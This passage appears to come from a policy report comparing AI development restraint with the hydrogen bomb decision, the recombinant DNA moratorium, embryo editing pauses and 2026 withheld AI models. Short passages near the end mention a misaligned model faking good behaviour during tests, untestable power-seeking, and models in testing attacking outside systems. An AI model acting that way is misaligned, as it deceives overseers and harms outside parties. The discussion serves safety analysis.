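The American government did offer to give up its monopoly. A group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who would soon run the country's atomic programme, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and do the dangerous parts of atomic work itself, with mines and plants spread across many countries. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in 1946. According to PBS, he added a demand for swift and sure punishment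 of violators, over Acheson's and Lilienthal's protests. The Soviet Union would have had no veto over the punishment, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet government rejected the plan. Draft treaties that would authorise only one AI project worldwide face a similar difficulty if one side is already far ahead and asks the other to stop trying.

Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the Super to "stay ahead". So the question of holding back came up only after the American monopoly had ended. But the United States still had a large stock of bombs, the Soviet Union had tested one, and neither country knew how to make a Super. McGeorge Bundy, national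 security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told the story of what followed Strauss's proposal in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

### The advice to hold back

The Commission consulted its panel of scientific advisers, who met on October 29 and 30 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Eight of the nine members attended, and none supported a crash programme.

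The General Advisory Committee (1949) described a weapon in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily, would probably be needed to start the reaction. Once this worked, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. The members expected a blast hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, with damage over hundreds of square miles, and they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. They also warned that only an actual test would settle whether a design worked, so the country could not find out whether the weapon was possible without building it.

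They supported other nuclear weapons efforts, and recommended making more fissionable material, developing atomic weapons for battlefield use and continuing work on the booster, a fission bomb that uses a little fusion to burn more efficiently.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They argued that its only purpose was to devastate vast areas, so using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a scale approaching genocide. They thought mankind would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon could work, and that by refusing to build it, the United States could set an example that put some limit on total war. Oppenheimer later conceded, in testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that the statement he signed opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort.

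The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted the United States to combine its own restraint with an invitation to other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries would probably detect the test that any serious programme needed, even without inspectors.

Both groups said that if the Soviet Union built a Super anyway, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against its use. If this was true, the United States could safely hold back even if the Soviet Union did not, and the decision could rest on the moral arguments.

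The Commission itself divided three to two. Its chairman, Lilienthal, opposed the Super, and his memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), included the view of Henry Smyth, who agreed with him. Smyth pointed out that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He also thought the Soviet test had made the Baruch Plan outdated, and wanted new negotiations to begin with an American refusal to build the Super.

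### The case for going ahead

In a letter to Truman, McMahon disputed the claim that existing bombs were enough. If the Super added nothing to the arsenal, he argued, there was no reason to single it out for horror, and if it was destructive on a new scale, its military role would be decisive. He calculated that it would take 23 fission bombs to match one Super that destroyed 150 square miles. He argued that an attacker with half a dozen Supers could flatten the largest industrial areas and use his fission bombs on air bases, leaving the victim little to retaliate with.

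His own figures also support the committee's case. He put the areas of Moscow and Leningrad at about 120 and 110 square miles, so by his ratio about 35 fission bombs would cover both. Few other Soviet cities were large enough to need a Super. The committee could argue without contradiction that the weapon would add little against actual Soviet cities and still endanger everyone, because nothing limited its size. McMahon's better argument was about speed and surprise, since a single aircraft could now do as much damage as a large raid, even if it missed its target by ten miles.

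In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss argued that the United States should not unilaterally renounce a weapon its enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. He did not think the Kremlin would believe a renunciation. He also thought that if the United States renounced the weapon and later changed its mind, the reversal might look like a declaration of hostile intent at a delicate moment. This is a problem for any public promise to wait, because ending the wait would itself send a signal.

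The physicist Edward Teller, the Super's leading advocate, had believed since 1945 that if the bomb was possible, the United States could delay its development by some years but not prevent it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) similarly told the Secretary of Defense that an American decision not to develop the weapon would not stop others from doing so, and that sole Soviet possession would be "intolerable".

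### Seven minutes

Truman had asked three men to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the Super, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson wanted it, and Acheson, now Secretary of State, was undecided. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and could not see why they thought the Soviet Union would follow an American example. He also recognised that once someone showed the bomb would work, the country would promptly start making it. By January 19 the Joint Chiefs had persuaded Truman. When the three advisers met with him on January 31, 1950, he asked whether the Russians could do it. They nodded, and he said that there was then no choice.

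In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), President Truman said only that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The public then learned that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British delegation, was a Soviet spy. In early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb.

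The United States started the crash programme before anyone had done some fairly basic calculations. Within months the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant found that igniting the deuterium would take far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then found that the fusion reaction would probably die out even if the deuterium were ignited. In August 1950, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, which uses a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burns.

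The first test of their design, called Mike, on November 1, 1952, released energy equal to 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel on August 12, 1953, but York puts its strength at a few hundred thousand tons, probably less than the largest American fission bomb. The Soviet Union first tested a true superbomb on November 22, 1955. The next day Strauss (1955), by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported its size to President Eisenhower as one to five million tons.

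### What the spies gave and what the tests gave

Fuchs told the Soviet Union about the design of the American atomic bomb. The rest of the world learned from Hiroshima that such a bomb was possible, which is useful to a government deciding whether to spend a fortune on one. The stolen design must have spared Soviet physicists some false starts, but it did not supply uranium or reactors. The 1949 bomb used plutonium, so, as Time's *A Matter of Energy* noted, the Soviet Union had already built a large plant to make it. The American scientists who predicted in 1945 that the monopoly would last four or five years did not know about Fuchs. Better security might have lengthened the monopoly, but their forecast suggests not by much.

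The information Fuchs stole was probably worthless for building a hydrogen bomb. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history written in 1952 by Hans Bethe, the wartime head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Fuchs had attended the laboratory's conference on the Super in April 1946, but by the end of 1950 every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. Bethe thought that a Soviet programme based on it would have failed in the same way.

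Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the leak came from the Mike test. Its fallout drifted around the world, and a skilled chemist could have inferred from the mix of isotopes that the fuel had burned under enormous compression, the key to the new design. Bethe told them that a competent group could "very easily" have worked this out and that three years was about the right time to turn the clue into a bomb. He was judging what a good laboratory could have learned, and had no Soviet records showing that one did. But British scientists did find the key this way, from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Even without analysis of the fallout, Mike showed that a much better design existed.

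A leader that builds the next system therefore reveals something about it even if it keeps every document secret. AI companies do this whenever they announce what a new model can do. Algorithmic progress could also end an AI lead without any leak. Stealing an AI model's weights would be worse than Fuchs's theft, because the thief would have the working system and not just a description of it.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

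There is little evidence that the Soviet Union would have held back if the United States had. Bundy found no sign of hesitation in Moscow and noted that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting any. York dates the start of both countries' high-priority programmes to about the same time, late 1949 or early 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness.

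York therefore asked what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. He assumed that the Americans would have kept improving fission bombs, including the 500-kiloton bomb they tested in November 1952. In what he called the worst plausible world, the Soviet Union would still have tested its superbomb in November 1955. The Americans, alarmed by the Soviet test of August 1953 and with better computers than in 1950, would have tested theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would not have mattered, because a country needs years after its first test to build a large stock. In the world York thought most probable, the Soviet Union would have had no Mike test to learn from and would have succeeded only in 1957 or 1958, after the Americans.

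York also thought delay might have lasted until both countries had leaders more interested in arms control, though he put the chance well below even. He considered the small risk worth taking. Bundy accepted York's technical case but not his political judgment. He argued that no president could have survived politically if he had held off and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough.

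Bundy complained that Truman never heard a third option, which was to propose a ban on thermonuclear tests, close to what Fermi and Rabi had in mind. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would have left both sides free to do theoretical work. If the Soviet Union had refused or cheated, the United States could have gone ahead with public support. McMahon had dismissed a similar idea as a "paper pledge", though he admitted that a full test would be hard to hide. Secrecy was probably one reason the idea was not pursued, since few people knew of the debate and nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate. Stalin might still have refused, but the United States would have lost little by asking.

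### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nobody in 1949 worried that the Super would pursue aims of its own. Strauss told Truman that the danger lay "in human behavior" and not in the weapon's physical nature, and his opponents also feared how it would be used. The designers' technical worry was that the bomb would fizzle. Research could show whether it would work, but there was no equivalent of alignment research that could have made it safer to own. The conditions for ending restraint were therefore political. The committee's majority wanted to wait for world opinion to change, while a developer that waits until it understands alignment is waiting for a research result it can work towards alone.

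Holding back was also easier in some ways than it would be with AI. The committee knew of no peaceful use for the Super, so giving it up would not have delayed any cures, as holding back AI could. A violation would also have been revealed by the test explosion, while an AI training run is much harder to detect. The most important difference may be that the United States already had a stock of atomic bombs, which let the committee argue that the country could safely come second. A country that stopped short of superintelligence might have nothing comparable to deter a rival that kept going.

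### Reassuring the countries behind

If coming second is that dangerous, a country far behind in AI may decide not to wait for the leader to act. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which other governments fear that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way everywhere, indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible, but a government with this fear may launch a preventive attack, even at the risk of nuclear war. By "restraint" they mean that the leader may have the powerful system but commits itself not to use it to threaten other countries' survival.

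Such a promise is hard to believe because the gains from breaking it would be so large. In the model, the leader sends a signal, the rival decides whether to attack, and the leader, if left alone, decides whether to exploit its advantage. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and breaking a public promise would damage its reputation by 30. It would make the promise, wait and break it, for a gain of 70. Only a penalty of at least 100 would hold it back. Spending 30 in advance to show good faith works even worse. The money is gone whatever the government does later, so an aggressive government would spend it as readily as a peaceful one.

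Patell and Guest therefore prefer costs that the leader recovers only by behaving well. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But a loss that would be enormous today might be trivial to a country made much richer by powerful AI, and that country might take its chips back by force. Intentions can also change, so a rival that trusts the current president may still fear the next one, or fear what the current one will want once domination is possible.

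They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one. Such a rival needs only enough reassurance to see war as the worse option. Regular diplomacy, tighter congressional control over the use of force, and written rules requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty might together provide that reassurance.

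The strongest assurance they discuss would be AI that cannot or will not help its owner to attack, even when ordered to. Building an AI that reliably refuses is an unsolved technical problem, closely related to alignment, so a state that has stopped scaling because it cannot solve alignment cannot offer this guarantee. It could instead offer evidence that it has not built the dangerous system, but to trust that evidence, its rivals would need some way to rule out a secret data centre.

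## Two moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA and heritable genome editing

Unlike the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb, the molecular biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 were waiting for a research result. They wanted to know whether bacteria carrying foreign genes could make people ill, and within about five years they had an answer. In 2015 biologists asked for a pause on making babies from gene-edited embryos. One of their conditions for ending it was the agreement of society at large, and more than ten years later nobody knows what would satisfy that condition.

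### An experiment postponed

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources. Bacteria carry some of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher can cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, insert a piece of DNA from a frog or a virus, and return the loop to a bacterium, which then copies the foreign piece every time it divides. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the added piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own.

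In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. If the joined DNA got into *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used, it might spread, because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the work. He could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

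Other researchers were less patient. Donald Fredrickson, who later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, describes one dispute in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had made hybrid viruses and would share them only with researchers who promised to take precautions. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now ran Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. The NIH eventually made recipients sign such a promise, and a number of them broke it.

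In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for guidance, and the Academy asked Berg for advice. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974 and decided to ask scientists everywhere to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments.

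### What the 1974 letter suspended

In the public letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was building plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that colleagues weigh the plans carefully. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

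In the letter, the signatories asked scientists to hold back until they had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Either was enough, so a researcher who did not yet know whether a modified bacterium was dangerous could go ahead once it was contained in the laboratory. The signatories also asked for an international meeting early the next year, where the pause could be reviewed.

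According to the National Library of Medicine, scientists universally observed the moratorium, though many protested. Berg, Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven signatories, which probably helped, since they were giving up experiments that few others were as well placed to do.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

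The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who was there, later described the difficulty as "concentric circles of ignorance". Nobody could learn how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. Fredrickson makes the same point about the panel on animal DNA, whose members were restricting the work needed to answer their questions.

The participants dealt with this through containment. Laboratories already had ways to keep germs in, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on adding biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the lab. A group of researchers stayed up that night and by morning had designed, on paper, a safer virus for carrying genes.

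The scientists at the conference disagreed about how much caution was enough. When a panel proposed detailed rules for work with plasmids, Watson called for the moratorium to end without such rules, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Lewis dissented alone from his panel in a minority report, asking that work with animal virus DNA wait for safer carriers, and the panel later moved some way towards his position. An open letter from the activist group Science for the People asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen to a scientist whose experiment injured someone. Fredrickson thinks this did much to unite the scientists.

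The organisers wrote a statement overnight. On the last morning Brenner proposed a vote on ending the pause and letting work proceed with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority were in favour. Four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

Containment rules replaced the moratorium after seven months, although no one had yet shown that the experiments were safe. The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk and matched each to a level of containment. Precautions were to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in. Some work stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning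 toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules also noted that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether added DNA helps or hinders their survival. Molecular biologists could build the new organisms but did not usually study these questions, so they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology to judge the danger.

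### The graded rules of 1976

The NIH turned the statement into detailed guidelines, released in June 1976. It described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). The guidelines barred some experiments outright and assigned each permitted experiment levels of physical and biological containment.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
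| P2 | Safety cabinets for procedures that might spray droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air pressure that draws air into the whole laboratory, so that none drifts out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
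| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

The NIH wanted both kinds of containment because the weakened strain could add to the protection of a closed room but not replace it. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, and if a litre of EK2 bacteria escaped, about 10,000 would survive.

The rules bound only institutions that took federal money, but the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold support from anyone who ignored the rules. Private companies could choose whether to comply. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, many of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

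### Testing the fear

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Some of the evidence had been available earlier. Fredrickson writes that the plasmid panel at Asilomar had made similar calculations, but that the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them.

The most direct test of the Type 2 fear used polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice. NIH scientists planned to put its DNA into gut bacteria and see whether the bacteria could infect mice with the virus. Polyoma was a good choice because mice are its natural hosts and it had never been linked to disease in people.

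The experiment meant doing what people feared, so the scientists set it up in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, with an EK2 strain designed to die without chemicals that do not occur in nature. A legal minor living in nearby Frederick sued in May 1977 to stop it, and the government agreed to wait while it completed an environmental impact statement. The judge then let the work go ahead, finding in *Mack v. Califano* (Smith, 1978) that the bacteria were unlikely to get out, would die if they did, and carried a virus that had never been implicated in human disease.

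In results published in 1979, mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the cloned DNA could infect mice when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. Testing one virus in one weakened host could not settle every question about recombinant DNA, but researchers had chosen that combination to give themselves a good chance of detecting any danger.

By then the NIH had already begun to loosen its rules. Its December 1978 revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying classes. Anyone could now propose a further change, which the NIH published for comment and put to an advisory committee at an open meeting. It went on amending the rules about every three months. This process is close to the standing rule that Carlsmith prefers to a single long pause. Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made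 millions of recombinant clones and that no one had demonstrated an actual hazard.

Fredrickson objects to calling the pause unnecessary on the basis of what people learned afterwards. Given what they knew in 1974, a seven-month delay was a small burden. The stricter rules were a larger burden because they lasted until the end of 1978 and pushed some work into scarce high-containment laboratories.

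### The fight in Cambridge

The moratorium also frightened people. Harvard University was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in June 1976 a local newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* says Vellucci warned there about a creation that might destroy its creator.

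On July 7 the Cambridge City Council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and later extended it by three months. It also appointed a citizens' review board, whose members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. Talbot notes that none of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for another 25, and in January 1977 unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions. In February the council, including Vellucci, unanimously passed an ordinance that required, for instance, that each institution write a manual of all its procedures.

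In Cambridge, politicians wanted more restraint than the scientists did, whereas critics of restraint expect impatient politicians to end it early. The politicians stopped wanting more after a board of ordinary residents had looked closely at the precautions. The board could judge the precautions because it had a definite question to answer, whether these rules were enough for these experiments. Some opponents had an objection that no laboratory design could have met. Walter Gilbert, then a Harvard professor, remembers people who thought that moving genes between species violated God's law.

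George Church, a Harvard geneticist, says the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored people who might use the technique to cause harm on purpose. The safety record does not resolve this criticism, and the tests that ended the restrictions dealt only with the hazard the scientists had in mind.

### Why this wait could end

In *Trust in Science*, Guttinger (2017) compares the two moratoria and explains that a precaution can end only if researchers have a way to study the danger without exposing anyone to it. For example, airlines for years made passengers switch off electronic devices during take-off and landing in case the signals disturbed the aircraft. Manufacturers could test for this in empty planes on the ground, and the ban was lifted.

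Containment also gave molecular biologists a place to take the risky step on a small scale, first with a flask of weakened bacteria in a sealed room and then with a few mice. They could loosen the rules one class of experiment at a time. By 1974, recombinant DNA techniques had spread to only a few laboratories, which shared enzymes and plasmids and mostly depended on the same funder. Scientists could also check the exit condition, because bacteria either survive outside the laboratory or do not. Guttinger cautions that some scientists still doubt that contained experiments can settle whether organisms that leave the laboratory, such as genetically modified crops, are safe.

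### Editing embryos

CRISPR–Cas9, the tool behind the second moratorium, uses a strand of RNA to guide a DNA-cutting enzyme to a matching sequence. As the cell repairs the cut, researchers can delete or replace the sequence. Earlier tools required a new protein for each target, while CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA, which made editing cheap enough for laboratories around the world. Editing an embryo is a form of heritable genome editing because the change can reach its future eggs or sperm and so pass to its descendants.

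Eighteen people met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss heritable genome editing. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, then joined colleagues in urging scientists to discourage any attempt to make edited babies while supporting research on how well the editing tool worked. Almost 500 people attended an international summit in Washington that December. Its organising committee, chaired by Baltimore, declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use until the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

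Edited human embryos are easier to contain than engineered bacteria because they cannot survive outside the laboratory unless implanted. Research continued under a rule against implantation, and in February 2016 the British regulator approved a project to edit human embryos. A widely used rule limits such research to the first 14 days of development.

Guttinger argues that this safe space lets researchers answer only half of the safety question. They can check the embryo's DNA for cuts in the wrong place, which happen within the first days, but they cannot find out what a correct edit does to a person. A stretch of DNA may serve several purposes, so a change that prevents one disease might cause another at age 50. Researchers could learn this only by letting the embryo become a person and waiting, which the moratorium forbids.

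He considers two solutions. Mice can give an early idea, but doctors do not approve a drug based on mouse studies alone, and he sees no reason why embryo editing should need less evidence. Extending the 14-day limit would reveal more about early development but nothing about adulthood. He concludes that any full test of safety would break the moratorium. The summit's wording is less strict, because it refers to balancing risks against benefits and alternatives. Every new treatment has a first patient, and someone has to decide when the remaining uncertainty is tolerable, but that patient can usually consent, unlike an embryo.

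The consensus condition is even harder to meet. The committee did not say which society had to agree, how large a majority was enough, or who would judge when agreement had been reached. Scientists cannot work towards consensus the way the polyoma group worked towards its result. But the condition is useful because it stops a laboratory from ending the pause for everyone just by publishing good safety data, and it gives weight to objections unrelated to safety, like those Gilbert remembers.

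### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to protect them from HIV by disabling the gene CCR5, which the virus uses to enter cells. The father was HIV-positive, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from infecting his children, so the girls gained little from a procedure with unknown lifelong effects. Scientists around the world condemned it. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

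The summit's conditions had not stopped him, and most of the world learned what he had done only after the children were born. But his breach did not set off a race. Other scientists had nothing to gain by following him quickly, and his punishment showed them what they would risk. If the technology had been strategic, a country that feared falling behind would have had a reason to copy him.

In March 2019 Berg was among 18 scientists and ethicists who called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on all clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad consensus among its own people. This made the consensus condition more manageable, because a parliament or a referendum can decide for a country and nothing comparable exists for humanity. In May 2025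 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. It is easy to check whether a fixed period has ended, but it can end without anyone having learned more.

The restraint has lasted since then for several reasons. By 2020, roughly 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and none expressly allowed them. In the United States, Congress has used its spending laws since late 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials, though it must keep renewing the ban. A doctor who defied the rules would risk losing their licence and job and, since the Shenzhen verdict, going to prison. Holding back also gives up little, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

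The pressure now comes partly from companies. Preventive, an American startup, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported in September 2026 on another, Origin Genomics in New York, led by its founder and chief executive, Cathy Tie. Origin was testing its method of repairing defective genes in cells, and aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes out of embryos outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, it will have evidence that it meets the safety condition and investors who expect a return, while the consensus condition will be as vague as it was in 2015. Companies with good data will then have a strong argument that they should not have to wait indefinitely for an undefined consensus.

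### What an AI developer would have

An AI developer without rivals would share some of the advantages that molecular biologists had in 1974. Few organisations can train the largest models, and a developer can raise capability in steps and study each step in private. It can also run a model thousands of times, inspect its internal activity and delete it, which nobody can do with a child whose genome has been edited.

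An AI developer's containment would be worse than that of the recombinant DNA researchers. A developer can build something like a P4 laboratory by cutting a model off from the internet, but it has no equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. A model's size offers some protection, because one that needs hundreds of specialised chips will not run on a thief's laptop, but algorithmic progress weakens that protection. The attacks that Amodei described show that AI systems used in ordinary work are already far from isolated.

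The tests would also be harder to trust. A capable misaligned model might recognise an experiment and behave well until it was over, which the polyoma bacteria could not do. Even if the model did not deceive its testers, Guttinger's problem with embryos would remain. No developer can safely create a situation in which an AI could get away with seizing power, so none can directly test whether it would. Developers can test weaker models instead, as biologists test mice instead of people, but this leaves the same gap in the evidence. Bostrom's plan to build the system and then study it before launch assumes that AI can be tested safely, as recombinant DNA could, but AI may turn out to be more like embryo editing.

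A government could pass a law to support an AI developer's restraint, but the prohibited act would be harder to define than it is for heritable genome editing. A ban on edited babies forbids one recognisable act, implanting an edited embryo, and a violation eventually produces a child whose DNA can show what happened. Training a model is a matter of degree, and a finished model can sit undetected on a server.

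Professional sanctions would also be weaker in AI. The NIH could discipline biologists because it paid for their work, but compliance by private companies was always voluntary. The leading AI companies raise their own money and employ their own researchers. A single state-funded project would be more like the NIH of 1976, except that the funder would also be the body that wanted the result.

A developer could adopt a consensus condition much like the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. The developer could then not end the wait on its own, which would protect the public if it convinced itself too easily that its AI was safe. But it would be harder to keep people waiting for AI than for embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease already have another way to have a healthy child, while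 a company that stopped developing AI would be holding back a product with paying customers and, if Bostrom's hopes are right, a cure for people who have no other treatment.

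## AI models withheld from release in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both finished AI models that customers would have paid for and withheld them from release. Both companies had rivals a few months behind, so their decisions are weak evidence of how long a developer without rivals could wait. But any developer that withholds a model has to decide when to release it and how to manage it until then.

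### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said this skill followed directly from the model's general ability with software, because a model that can understand and modify complex programs can also find their weak points. It is therefore hard to build a model that is good at programming but lacks this dangerous skill.

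Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could search their own code for flaws. Participants paid $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced, so Anthropic still earned some revenue while withholding the model from the public. Axios (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies.

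By June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Few proposed AI delays produce countable results like these. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, and a list of 10,000 unfixed flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

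Anthropic never fully lifted the restriction on Mythos. It gave more partners access and, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, released a safer version called Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Because OpenAI was close behind, Anthropic could protect unrepaired software only until other companies had similar models and made their own decisions about releasing them. A developer without rivals could keep its model restricted until the software was repaired.

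In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test the security of new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman planned a limited rollout, but told employees that OpenAI had made clear this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

### GPT-6 Astra

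In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the recent OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which models in internal testing attacked outside systems, and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

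OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It released the model on September 3, about three and a half weeks after that report. By then it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

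OpenAI slowed down because it could not rule out a danger, and released Astra after confirming the danger. In between, it worked on its precautions. It restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers and gave the model to a limited set of organisations a few days before its paying customers. In August it had also set out plans to secure its research environments and to monitor more of models' written reasoning.

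This is a defensible way to use a threshold. A hospital that identifies a dangerous germ moves the work to a better laboratory rather than refusing to handle it. But such a policy allows a dangerous model to be released once the safeguards are good enough, which is much harder for outsiders to check than whether the model is dangerous. In this case, the company judging the safeguards was also rewriting the policy that set the standard for them.

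### GPT-6.1 Astra

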